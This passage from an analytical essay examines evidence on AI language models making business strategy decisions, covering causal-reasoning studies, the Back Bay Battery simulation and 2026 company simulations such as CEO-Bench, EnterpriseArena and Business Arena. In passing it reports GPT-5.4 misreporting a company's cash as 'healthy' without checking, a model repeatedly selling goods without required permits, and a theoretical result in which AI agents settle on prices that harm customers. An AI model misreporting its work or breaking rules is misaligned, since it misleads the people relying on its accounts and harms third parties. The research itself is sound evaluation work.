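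Still, Felin and Holweg compare a typical language model with the Wright brothers, who were not typical managers. Lakhani argues that the right comparison is with human experts as they actually perform. In a study by his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about half of all cavities. He says that executives rarely use formal causal logic and mostly rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information.

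### Causal models and shortcuts

A model can predict well without learning what causes what. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York, and it gave valid directions almost every time. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its answers included many streets that don't exist. When they closed 1 per cent of the streets and required detours, the model's accuracy fell to 67 per cent, though a driver with a correct map could have gone round the closures.

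In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained another model on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets. The law of gravity implied by its answers looked nothing like Newton's and changed depending on which solar systems they used. The model had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits.

These experiments used models trained for a single task, so the results may not apply to large language models, whose training data also includes maps and physics textbooks. The experiments still show that a board shouldn't take accurate forecasts as proof that a system understands the business. The same caution applies to a manager whose forecasts have been right in a stable market.

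Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) tested language models as experimenters. The models had to find out which objects make a machine light up by choosing which ones to place on it. They did well when any one of the right objects was enough. They often failed when the machine needed two objects together, and adults tend to make the same mistake. The models improved when the researchers had them list possible rules and eliminate those that the results contradicted. Strategic decisions often resemble the two-object case because their parts depend on one another.

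In the *Strategy Science* debate, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman reviews the wider research and concludes that language models tend to be worse than people at causal reasoning. They are better at recognising that one event usually precedes another than at applying a causal principle in a new setting, and their explanations for their answers are fragile. Most of the studies she cites date from 2023 to 2025.

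Some of this evidence has dated quickly. Felin and Holweg, whose paper was accepted in September 2024, cite the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles designed to test whether AI can solve new problems, as an example of what AI could not yet do. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name solved 97.5 per cent of the original version of ARC.

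The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, is closer to experimenting, because the system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is strong evidence that AI systems can learn rules by acting. But a player risks almost nothing by making a move in a game and sees the result immediately, unlike someone making a strategic decision.

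### Why success in mathematics carries over only partly

Even if a language model can produce new knowledge only by a random fluke, as Felin and Holweg wrote, that can be enough when there is a way to identify the fluke. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and other software runs and scores each result. The best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method required.

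Mathematics suits this approach because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A program can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's attempts at a proof is correct. With 5,000 attempts, the model has a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker will find it.

Suppose a model proposes 5,000 strategies, of which five are good. No program can check them, so the firm uses an evaluator that approves 90 per cent of good strategies and 10 per cent of bad ones. It will approve four or five good strategies and about 500 bad ones, so fewer than one approved strategy in 100 is good. Producing ten times as many proposals doesn't improve these odds. An evaluator that approved only one bad strategy in 1,000 would raise the share of good ones to nearly half. A firm would therefore gain far more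 from better evaluation than from more ideas, whether the ideas come from people or from AI.

Csaszar agrees that checking is the main obstacle. A chess program learns from winning and losing, and he thinks AI can learn strategy only if researchers find a comparable signal. His suggestions include testing whether systems can predict product launches or the stock market's reaction to company announcements, and having experts rate AI-generated plans. Product launches eventually produce real results, but the other measures show what investors or experts believe at the time. A system trained on those beliefs might learn to propose strategies that appeal to people with conventional views.

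Unlike a proof, which remains valid after everyone has read it, a profitable strategy may also stop working once competitors copy it, so even a reliable check of last year's strategies would need repeating.

Firms can still test parts of a strategy in small randomised trials, much as the Wrights tested lift on small wings, and an AI system could design these trials. The Wrights could learn from small wings because air flows around them in much the same way as around large ones, but the results of a small business trial don't always hold at full scale. Local competitors may not notice one foreign shop, for example, but could start a price war if the firm opens fifty.

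## Present profit against investment in the future

Testing a new strategy, even on a small scale, takes money and attention away from the business a firm already has. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) described this as a choice between exploration and exploitation. Exploitation means using and refining what already works, as when a bakery finds a cheaper way to make its bread. Exploration means spending resources to find out what might work better, as when the bakery tries selling lunches.

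A firm that only explores pays for many experiments and never gets good at anything, while one that only exploits what it already knows can get stuck in a business worse than others it has never tried.

### Why experience favours exploitation

March argued that firms learning from results drift towards exploitation, or improving what they already do, because its returns come sooner and are more certain than those from trying something new. A bakery can tell within weeks whether a cheaper way of making bread saves money, but it may need years to find out whether serving lunches pays. As the bakery gets better at making bread with practice, lunches look less attractive, even if they would eventually earn more.

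Suppose a firm's old product earns 10 million a year. A new product would earn 6 million in its first year and 1 million more each year after that, as the firm gets better at making it. The firm can make only one of the two. If it switches, it earns less than before for four years and doesn't make up the shortfall until the end of the ninth year. After eight years it has earned 76 million instead of 80 million, but it earned 13 million in the eighth year instead of 10 million.

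How wise the switch looks after eight years depends on whether one counts the money earned so far or the business the firm now has. The same choice affects how one interprets the best-known test of language models on this problem.

### The Back Bay Battery simulation

Allen and McDonald had language models play Back Bay Battery, a business-school teaching simulation. The player runs a fictional battery maker for eight years. At the start, about 80 per cent of revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from a new type, the supercapacitor.

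Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a research budget between the two technologies. The budget can't exceed 3 per cent of forecast revenue, so it never covers everything. Around the fourth year, foreign competitors cut their prices and sales of the established battery fall, whatever the player does. Supercapacitors need several years of steady research before many customers want them, but sales can then grow very quickly.

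A player can make good profits by ignoring supercapacitors and cutting the cost of the old battery, but the company usually ends up weaker than it began. A player who spends too much on supercapacitors too early runs out of money. The best results usually come from protecting the old business while making modest, early investments in the new one. In the standard version, the simulation "fires" players who lose money three years in a row or whose sales fall far short of their forecasts.

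Allen and McDonald tested 21 proprietary and 13 open-source models. Each year a program sent the model the company's figures and market news, and the model replied with 14 numbers and an explanation.

Advice on how to win Back Bay Battery is publicly available, so the researchers disguised the simulation. They renamed the company EnergyCo, for example, and called supercapacitors "quantum storage cells". When they asked six models how to win the original, four gave detailed descriptions that matched the teaching materials. None of the six could say anything useful about the EnergyCo version. However, this check would not reveal whether a model recognised the game from its structure once it began to play.

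For comparison, the researchers used the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American university between 2018 and 2025. The students made an average total profit of $62.1 million, with a standard deviation of roughly $80 million. Because their results varied so widely, beating the average student is a modest standard. However, the students were taking a course that covered exploration and disruptive technologies, and probably expected to have to invest in the new battery.

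### High profit and little growth

The composite score combines three measures:

- total profit over the eight years
- total revenue, leaving out supercapacitor revenue in the final year
- supercapacitor revenue in the final year

Each measure is rescaled so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1:

scaled result = (result − worst result) / (best result − worst result).

The composite score is the average of the three scaled results.

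Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, had the highest score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the student average. But later and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below it. Most open-source models scored well below the proprietary ones.

GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made relatively high profits but ended with very little supercapacitor revenue. In one case, GPT-5 paused all supercapacitor research, citing "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". March thought these features would deter firms from exploration. The poor fit was also a reason to do the research, which was meant to produce a battery that customers wanted.

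Up to about o4-mini, models that did better on a test of graduate-level science also tended to do better at Back Bay Battery, but among the most recent models the relationship reversed. Allen and McDonald suggest that training for subjects such as coding and science may have made models worse at handling uncertainty. That is possible, but the scoring and the instructions may also explain much of the decline.

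### How much depends on the score and the instructions

Weighting the three measures equally favours growth, because two of them, total revenue and final supercapacitor revenue, measure much the same thing. Their correlation across the models' runs was 0.76.

In an invented example, a cautious model has scaled results of 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for supercapacitors, while a balanced model has 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. With equal weights, the balanced model scores 0.63 and the cautious model 0.43. The cautious model scores higher if profit counts for more than 60 per cent and the other two measures share the rest equally. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that their score is sensitive to the weights and advise reading it alongside the three separate measures.

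An owner who planned to close the company after eight years would care only about profit and might prefer GPT-5's strategy. But most boards want to sell the company or keep running it, so they would also care about its position at the end of the eight years.

In their standard instructions, Allen and McDonald asked only for "the requested strategic decisions for the upcoming year" and set no goal. They therefore ran a second version, in which they told models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. They set the deadline at the end of year 10, although the simulation lasts eight years. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than before. Models such as o3-mini did much worse because they spent too heavily on supercapacitors and were fired early.

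With this goal, newer models generally did better than older ones, although scores were lower overall. The decline among newer models therefore depends partly on the goal being left open. In neither version was the goal to maximise the company's long-run value, which is probably what a board would want.

Another test removed the possibility of being fired. GPT-5 and o3 still made high profits and neglected supercapacitors, so the risk of being fired does not explain that pattern. But GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the study, came first, while o3-mini dropped noticeably. Its success in the standard version had owed a lot to cautious pricing, which kept it from being fired. In many runs it had invested very little in supercapacitors and still finished with about $50 million in revenue from them, so the overall winner was not a particularly good example of investing in the future.

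Allen and McDonald ran the newest models in December 2025, so their results may not apply to models released since. In March 2026 the project's results page, *BBB Benchmark*, still reported a "recent regression by the latest state-of-the-art models".

Scores in this simulation are also limited evidence of how well a model would make strategic decisions for a real company. The simulation's designers built it to teach that established firms should invest early in new technologies, and it rewards players who do. Many new technologies never find a market, so a model that invested in every new technology might do well at Back Bay Battery and still ruin a real company.

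### The same advice for everyone

Language models give different advice when they have no budget to manage. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) had models choose between opposing strategies on seven common business questions. The models mostly chose standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, using AI to support workers over using it to replace them, and long-term planning over short-term planning. They did so regardless of which company the researchers described.

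The researchers call this habit of recommending fashionable ideas "trendslop". Levina (2026) says the choices were almost uniform across thousands of simulations. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, which summarises the study, reports that detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly. AI Marketing Insights' newsletter, *Weekly AI Marketing Brief*, puts the effect at about 11 per cent.

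Models tend to recommend long-term thinking, yet several put present profit first when they had to run a company. The two studies may have used different models, but a simpler explanation is that choosing the long term in a survey question requires no sacrifice, whereas in Back Bay Battery it means giving up profit this year. A board that wants to know how an AI system would spend its money should therefore give it a budget to manage in a simulation rather than rely on its stated principles.

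If nine firms in ten should plan for the long term, a model that always recommends this will be right 90 per cent of the time. But it is little help to the tenth firm, and a board usually wants advice because it doesn't know which kind of firm it has. Human advisers follow fashions too, and Fortune (2026) suggests that AI may just present an old problem in a new medium. But human advisers differ from one another, while thousands of firms can consult the same model.

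The value of a strategy often depends on how many others choose it. Suppose ten firms can each sell either premium or budget furniture. The premium market yields 100 million a year in total profit and the budget market 60 million, and firms in the same market share its profit equally. "Go premium" is good advice for the first firm that asks. If all ten follow it, each earns 10 million, while any one of them could have earned 60 million by having the budget market to itself. If six firms chose premium and four chose budget, the premium firms would earn about 17 million each and the budget firms 15 million each.

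This example may exaggerate the problem. The study shows that models recommend the same broad direction, not that they give every firm an identical plan. Ten firms told to "be different" can still do so in different ways, one through design and another through faster delivery.

Variety is also useful inside a firm. March simulated an organisation of 50 people who held beliefs about 30 facts. People gradually adopted the organisation's official beliefs, while the organisation learned from members who knew more than it did. Eventually everyone believed the same things, some of them false. The organisation ended up knowing more when people adopted its beliefs slowly, because it could learn only from those who still disagreed. By the same logic, a firm whose managers quickly adopt a language model's conclusion may lose the disagreement it needs to discover that the conclusion is wrong.

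### How an industry could get stuck

Firms could also stop exploring if each had an AI system that learned from its own results. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in the 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, analyses an industry in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. The paper proves its results mathematically and does not test real AI systems.

Each agent has a catalogue of possible business models, which may contain trillions of options. It forecasts the results of each, chooses the one that looks most profitable over a fixed number of years, and then updates its forecasts. It sees results only for the business models it has tried.

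The paper makes assumptions that favour the AI. The agents update their forecasts perfectly, one of the theories they consider is correct, and the market responds to any given set of choices the same way every year. Under these conditions, the industry eventually reaches a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is the best one according to its forecasts, and the forecasts are almost exactly right about what happens. They can still be badly wrong about business models nobody has tried.

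The paper illustrates this with two competing firms, which can each produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units at a cost of 10 per unit. The price is 100 minus the total number of units produced. The table shows the profit each agent initially forecasts and the profit its firm would actually make if its rival produced 22.5 units, leaving out random noise in the price.

| Units produced | Initial forecast of profit | Actual profit if the rival produces 22.5 |
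|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 837 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 778 | 1,125 |
| 45 | 534 | 1,013 |

Both agents choose 22.5 units because that quantity has the highest profit forecast. Profits turn out higher than predicted, so they keep choosing it. Neither agent learns that producing 30 units would have earned 1,125, because each updates its forecast only for the quantity it tries.

However, the extra profit might not last. If both firms produced 30 units, each would earn only 900. The firms therefore gain from their mistaken forecasts at the expense of customers, who pay 55 per unit instead of 40. The agents reach this result without communicating or threatening each other.

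A firm that gets stuck stops trying new business models, and this can happen long before the agents run out of options. It may still develop products, because a business model can include research and regular product launches. The paper argues that agents may settle into separate, profitable niches rather than all adopt the same strategy, since firms have good reasons not to copy one another. That is more plausible for agents that learn from their own firm's results than for a chatbot that gives every firm similar advice.

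The result does not directly apply to a changing market, because the proof requires the market's behaviour to stay the same. Change could make the forecasts inaccurate and lead an agent to try something else. It could also make an untried business model more valuable without the agent noticing. Programmers might reduce the problem by making agents occasionally test neglected options. The paper acknowledges that managers can get stuck in the same way, so the argument is not specific to AI.

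### Who would restart the search

In the paper's model, a manager can restart learning by adding a business model that was missing from the agent's catalogue. The paper assumes that people can sense that something is missing and look for it, while current AI systems can't. It bases this assumption partly on AI's poor results on the original ARC puzzles, which newer models have largely solved. The paper leaves open whether the human advantage will last.

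Even a manager with this ability may have little reason to use it. Suppose the manager can search for a business model that would lower costs. In simplified notation, the search is worthwhile if

*q* × *d* × (2*r* − 1) × *S* > *C* + *q* × (1 − *d*) × *V*.

Here *q* is the probability that the search succeeds, *S* is the total value of the savings, *C* is the cost of the search and of any disruption or retaliation that follows, and *V* is the value of carrying on as before. The market takes time to settle after a successful search, and *d* is the value today of one unit of money received after that delay. The probability that the firm keeps the savings is *r*. If it doesn't keep them, the formula assumes that it loses the same amount to more aggressive competition, so *r* appears as 2*r* − 1.

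Suppose *q* is 0.5, *d* is 0.8, *r* is 0.8, *S* is 100 million and *C* is 5 million. The left side is then 24 million. If the existing business is worth 100 million, the right side is 15 million and the manager should search for another strategy. If it is worth 300 million, the right side is 35 million and the manager should keep the current one. The reason to search therefore weakens as the AI's current strategy works better.

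The formula may understate this effect. The paper describes aggressive competition as driving profits towards zero, which could cost a successful firm far more than *S*. Firms that can raise money cheaply have more reason to search, because they can better afford to wait for the savings. The paper suggests that new companies, which have no profitable position to protect, may increasingly be the ones searching for new business models.

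## AI agents running simulated companies

In Back Bay Battery, a language model fills in 14 numbers a year for eight years. Several simulations published in 2026 are closer to real strategic decisions because the agent has to look for its own information, decide what to do each day, week or month, and deal with the effects later.

### How CEO-Bench works

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested 16 language models by having them run NovaMind, a fictional software subscription company. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent runs it for 500 simulated days. The score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run stops.

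In each simulated week, the agent can use 34 tools any number of times to set prices, buy advertising, pay for product development and customer support, rent server capacity and negotiate with large customers. It can also search a database with 19 tables of data such as payments and support requests, and read what customers post on a simulated social network. The agent writes and runs programs, so it can, for example, set a separate discount for each of several thousand customers.

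The customers fall into 26 groups with different tastes and budgets, and the agent has to pay for market research to discover some of them. Each customer has a maximum price, and demands more quality the more a plan costs. Customers subscribe only if

quality they perceive ≥ quality they require at that price,

and they review the decision every 30 days. The agent can't see what they require. It sees only who signs up, who complains and who leaves.

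The market also changes during the run. Customers' tastes drift, faster in some groups than in others. The economy expands and contracts, and the agent gets economic figures late. Competitors launch better products from time to time, which raises the quality that NovaMind's customers expect. In some of these launches, competitors can copy 20 to 50 per cent of the agent's general improvements, but they are slower to copy improvements made for one customer group.

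Each improvement in quality also costs more than the last. Under the simulator's formula, the first $5,000 a day that the agent spends developing the product for one group improves it as much as the next $10,000 does.

### One decision and its late consequences

Suppose an agent triples its advertising to one customer group in week 10. The money leaves the account at once. In simplified form, the number of people who then consider subscribing is

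prospects = reputation × unsold share of the market × economic conditions × (advertising + word of mouth).

Over the next few weeks, more people sign up and the sales figures look good. But the new customers also add to the load on the servers. If usage exceeds server capacity by 20 per cent, quality drops for every customer, including those who joined before the campaign. Outages become more likely, and support requests pile up.

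Satisfaction falls slowly, because the simulator averages each customer's latest experience with earlier ones. At the next monthly renewals, some customers cancel. Each cancellation damages the company's reputation, especially if the customer was very unhappy, and the damage spreads to related groups. If reputation falls by a fifth, the same advertising brings in a fifth fewer prospects.

By week 16, a competitor may have launched a product and the economy may have weakened. The agent sees fewer sign-ups and more cancellations. It faces a credit assignment problem, because it has to work out whether the cause is the competitor, the economy or the servers it failed to rent six weeks earlier. If it blames the competitor, it may spend its remaining cash on development and leave the servers overloaded.

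### Results

The table shows the three models that finished their best run with more than the $1 million they started with, two that did not, and a simple fixed rule that the researchers wrote for comparison.

| Player | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 runs |
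| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 runs |

Twenty-five of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Four models went bankrupt every time, and nine survived at least once but never finished above $1 million. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point in its best run but later lost nearly all of it.

The score counts only cash, so a model could score high without a healthy company that could continue after day 500. Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420. Both had earned their money early and then let the business decline. Claude Fable 5 still had about 7,000 subscribers on day 469, but it added only about $43,000 to its cash after that.

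### What the stronger agents did differently

Chen and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with three models that did badly. The two stronger models directed more of their advertising to the channel that worked best for each customer group, which they had to infer from past sales. In the first weeks, they also forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead much more accurately. Their notes contained more plans of the form "if this happens, do that". (The researchers measured this by counting the word "if", which is a crude test of planning.)

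The stronger models also spent a larger share of their development money on improvements for specific groups of customers. Claude Fable 5 spent 88 per cent this way, Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51 per cent and Grok 4.20 spent 11 per cent. These improvements were a good use of money because competitors were slower to copy them, though nobody had told the models this.

The models differed in how long they kept exploring. Claude Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in the run. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things at first but became passive once it had built up some cash. The older Claude Opus 4.7 soon began cutting its spending and waiting, and finished its best run with $70,620. A good strategy in this simulation loses money at first, even though losses would seem to call for cutting costs. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 by day 30.

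These comparisons can't show which habits caused the success. A model better at data analysis would probably forecast better, choose better advertising channels and make more money, even if the written contingency plans contributed nothing.

### Removing competitors and changing the software

Experiments within the simulator give firmer evidence about causes. Removing the competitors made the game much easier, and weakening them generally helped too. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested this way, so the size of the effect may differ for other models. Still, a good part of the difficulty seems to come from the constantly changing market.

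In another test, the company ran for only 50 days, and no model finished with more money than it started with. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models are weak even at short-term goals. But the company starts without customers and has to pay for its servers from the first day, so it isn't clear that anyone could make a profit that quickly.

The models' performance depended heavily on the software they ran in. In the main experiment, a simple program gave each model a few basic tools and cleared its history every simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a file of its own notes. The researchers then ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, their makers' own programs for writing software. Both models took fewer steps per simulated day and did worse than in the main experiment. The researchers suspect that instructions meant for programming interfered.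 A board reading about a model's simulation results therefore also needs to know what software the model ran in, because the same model may run a company quite differently in another product.

### How fair is the comparison with the fixed rule?

The simple fixed rule that beat every model offers three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month and concentrates on one customer group. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It adjusts server capacity to recent usage and stops optional spending if cash drops to $100,000. It does no market research, ignores social media and never negotiates with large customers.

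Simple rules can win when conditions are uncertain because they don't react to noise, but this one had other advantages. The researchers tried 24 versions of it and reported the best, using the same random seed (a number that fixes a simulator's sequence of chance events) that they used for the models. They could therefore see how each version performed in this market before choosing one, whereas the agents couldn't carry anything they learned from one run to the next. The rule also placed its advertisements using the simulator's own table of which channels work best, while the agents had to work that out from sales data.

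A simple strategy would have earned $15.8 million in this market, but the result doesn't show that anyone could have picked that strategy in advance. It would be fairer to choose the strategy using some seeds and then compare it with the models on others.

The models had an advantage of their own, because the researchers reported the best of three runs, while an owner who hires an agent gets only one. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol earned an average of about $3.8 million. Claude Fable 5 averaged at most $8.4 million, because it went bankrupt in one run and ended the other two with no more than $12.6 million each.

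Three runs are also too few to give much information about the risk of bankruptcy. A model that goes bankrupt 10 per cent of the time has a 24 per cent chance of doing so exactly once in three runs, and a model that goes bankrupt 60 per cent of the time has a 29 per cent chance. Observing one bankruptcy in three runs therefore does little to distinguish a fairly safe model from a very risky one.

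No people played CEO-Bench, so it doesn't show whether a human founder would have done better. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could in principle finish with about $2.2 billion, but this assumes it wins and keeps nearly everyone in all 26 groups. They describe the figure as a loose guide to how much room for improvement remains.

### EnterpriseArena and its two experts

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did include people. Its simulation, EnterpriseArena, puts the agent in charge of a consumer lending company's finances for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers.

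Each month the agent can do one of three things: close the books, try to raise money by borrowing or selling shares, or do nothing. Closing the books is the only way to get an accurate picture of the company's finances. The agent can also make up to 20 requests a month for information such as the current cash balance or a forecast.

A request for funding may fail, and if it succeeds, the company receives 70 to 100 per cent of the amount requested one to six months later. An agent that waits until the cash is nearly gone will therefore usually be too late.

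A company that runs out of cash scores zero. Otherwise,

score = 5 × revenue over the last 12 months + cash − $5,000 × number of information requests.

Five of the 11 models never survived to the end. Han and colleagues report that 16 per cent of all runs survived, although the survival rates they list for individual models average about 19 per cent. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, did far better than the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The table compares Qwen3.5-9B with the human experts.

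| | Human experts | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | $152.2 million | $78.8 million |
| Runs that survived | 100% | 80% |
| Successful attempts to raise money | 75% | 24% |
| Total money raised | $207.1 million | $92.4 million |
| Cash at the end | $136.7 million | $65.3 million |
| Share of months spent closing the books | 94.3% | 28.1% |

There were only two experts, finance professionals with more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience. They were apparently the same two people who had earlier checked that the simulator's accounts were realistic, since the years of experience match. That check covered complete runs, and the economy follows the same path in every run, so anyone who had seen one would know roughly when the downturn was coming. The experts built up a large reserve in the first 20 months, which Han and colleagues describe as anticipating the downturn. They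 may have shown good judgement, but they could also have remembered the downturn from the earlier check.

Another problem with the score is that it doesn't subtract outstanding debts or the share of the company that now belongs to new investors. Nearly all of the experts' $152.2 million was cash, and the company had raised more than that from lenders and investors. The revenue-based part of the score was worth roughly $15 million for the experts and about the same for Qwen3.5-9B. In the published rules, the chance of raising money also doesn't depend on how much the company asks for. Judging by the averages, the experts each raised money about three times and got nearly $70 million a time, while the small Qwen model raised money about four times and got some $24 million a time.

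A player could therefore raise the score considerably by asking for huge sums and leaving them in the bank. In a real company, selling $100 million in new shares doesn't make the existing owners $100 million richer. So the experts' higher scores are weak evidence that they ran a better business.

Survival is a better measure here, and the models failed in ways that are hard to excuse. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99 per cent of months. In one run it wrote that cash was "healthy at $6.3M" when the company had about $550,000 left and was a month from bankruptcy. It had quoted the previous month's balance without using a tool to check the new one. In another run, Qwen3.5-397B repeatedly requested forecasts and never closed the books. It requested emergency funding only when it had $261,000 left, although the money would take at least a month to arrive. An experienced corporate finance professional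 would be unlikely to make either mistake, even without a preview of the economy.

### Running a shop

*Business Arena* has a better statistical basis than the other two simulations. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, had 15 models each run an export shop ten times, for 30 simulated days each time. The shop starts with $80,000. The agent chooses products from real Alibaba listings, buys stock, sets prices for each country, answers customers and applies for permits.

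Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average final net worth, at $188,488, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at $168,867 and Claude Fable 5 at $164,204. Results varied so much between runs that ten runs can't establish which of these three is best. MiniMax M2.5 came last with $20,856. Just over half of all runs lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital intact in all ten runs.

Here, too, a program beat every model by a wide margin. The researchers wrote several programs, and the best finished with $436,195. Unlike the fixed rule in CEO-Bench, it used only information that the agents could also get, and it kept revising its demand estimates as sales came in. It still had an advantage, because the researchers had built the marketplace and could choose the best of their programs.

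Business Arena also breaks down each result, which is useful to anyone deciding what to delegate:

- Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84 per cent of customer inquiries into sales, more than any other model, but made little money overall.
- MiniMax M2.5 sold goods without the required permits so often that it paid an average of $51,750 in fines.
- Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid no fines at all.

In one run, GPT-5.5 recovered from a serious mistake. By day 19 it had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, some of which was hardly selling. It sold off the slow-moving goods, stopped advertising and rewrote its pricing program. This is encouraging because many models in CEO-Bench and EnterpriseArena kept following a failing plan until they ran out of money. But a shop can tell from its sales figures within days that a purchase was bad, much sooner than a board learns that a strategy is bad.

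Nine models played both CEO-Bench and Business Arena. Their rankings by best-run cash in CEO-Bench and by average net worth in Business Arena have a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lead in both. This suggests that the simulations measure some general ability to run a business, or at least a simulated one. One exception is Qwen 3.7 Max, which never went bankrupt in CEO-Bench but lost money on average in Business Arena, partly because it invested only 22 per cent of its starting capital.

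Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation by Andon Labs, has an agent run a single vending machine. Chen and colleagues report that in the second version, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into an average of about $5,700 over a simulated year. Once the agent has found good suppliers and products, profits grow fairly steadily. The decisions are narrower than in CEO-Bench and their effects come sooner, so a good result is stronger evidence that an agent can keep a routine going for a year than that it can choose a strategy.

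### Weighing conflicting advice

The agents in these simulations mostly decide alone, whereas a real chief executive has to deal with colleagues who disagree. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle such disagreement, using a benchmark that is also called CEO-Bench but is unrelated to Princeton's. The model has to move money between a company's divisions. It receives conflicting recommendations from four executives, responsible for finance, technology, operations and marketing, each of whom knows something the others don't.

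The researchers tested five models, all small or fairly old, once each on 13 scenarios. The models usually produced plans that respected the company's budget and other limits, scoring between 79 and 93. They did worse at judging how much money to move, scoring between 58 and 70. Some adopted one executive's view, and some became cautious whenever the signals were mixed.

These scores measure agreement with the test's designers. A program checks whether each plan falls within ranges the designers marked as acceptable, without simulating the plan's effect on the company. The designers base their view of boldness partly on a McKinsey analysis of 1,600 firms, in which those that moved more money between divisions created more value. But firms with better opportunities may also have had more reason to move money.

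Thirteen scenarios with one attempt each are also too few to compare the models reliably. Nemotron-9B had the lowest score overall but one of the highest scores on the scenarios with the sharpest conflicts, which may well be chance. The study is more useful as a list of mistakes to check for. For example, a board could test whether an AI adviser changes its recommendation when the same facts come from the head of marketing instead of the head of finance.

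### What a simulator with fixed rules can show

In a simulator, researchers can test what would have happened under different conditions, which they can't do with a real company's decisions. Removing the competitors from CEO-Bench is one such test. Pan and colleagues built a way to save a simulated shop at any moment and continue from there with a different model or decision. They also collected 150 runs for one study, far more than the number of big decisions any single firm could offer.

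So far, these studies have mostly tested different players on the same history. The main results of CEO-Bench and Business Arena each come from one seed, and EnterpriseArena repeats one sequence of economic events from real 2015 to 2025 data. EnterpriseArena disguises the dates, but a finance professional or a language model might still recognise the period. A strategy that succeeds in one history may have done so by luck. For example, if the downturn in EnterpriseArena had come in month 10, the experts might not have had time to build their reserve.

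In CEO-Bench, tastes drift, the economy fluctuates and competitors respond, but the market's rules stay fixed because the same equations produce these changes from the first day to the last. An agent that learns how competitors copy its products can therefore rely on that knowledge until day 500. A real competitor could start giving its software away or buy NovaMind's main supplier, which would make that knowledge much less useful. CEO-Bench does test whether an agent can cope with a changing market, and most of the models could not.

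The designers of these simulations set the probabilities, which the agents don't know. Real firms also face events that nobody has thought of, a kind of Knightian uncertainty. A simulator score can't show how well an agent deals with it.

CEO-Bench also represents the product as a quality score. Chen and colleagues chose this because they had found no reliable way to judge a proposal for a different kind of product, and they left out fundraising and legal compliance to keep the runs affordable. An agent can make NovaMind's software better or cheaper, but it can't decide to sell something else. Defenders of human judgement say that people are especially good at redefining a problem in this way. The simulation can't test this claim, even with human players, because they would have the same 34 tools.

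Designers can allow agents more freedom by having language models play the parties they deal with, but then an agent may succeed with tactics that would fail in a real business. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues point out that it can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. They therefore used explicit rules to decide almost everything in CEO-Bench. This prevents an agent from winning discounts through persuasion alone, but it also limits the simulation to responses its designers foresaw.

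Failure in a simulator is usually more informative than success. An agent that doesn't check its bank balance in a simple, invented company is unlikely to run a real one safely, unless the fault lies in the software around it. An agent that does well has shown that it can handle delayed effects, hidden preferences and competitors that react, as long as they follow a pattern it has time to learn. Researchers could make success more informative by changing some of the simulator's equations halfway through a run without telling the agent and measuring how long it takes to notice, but this would still test only changes that somebody had thought of.

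## AI agents running real businesses

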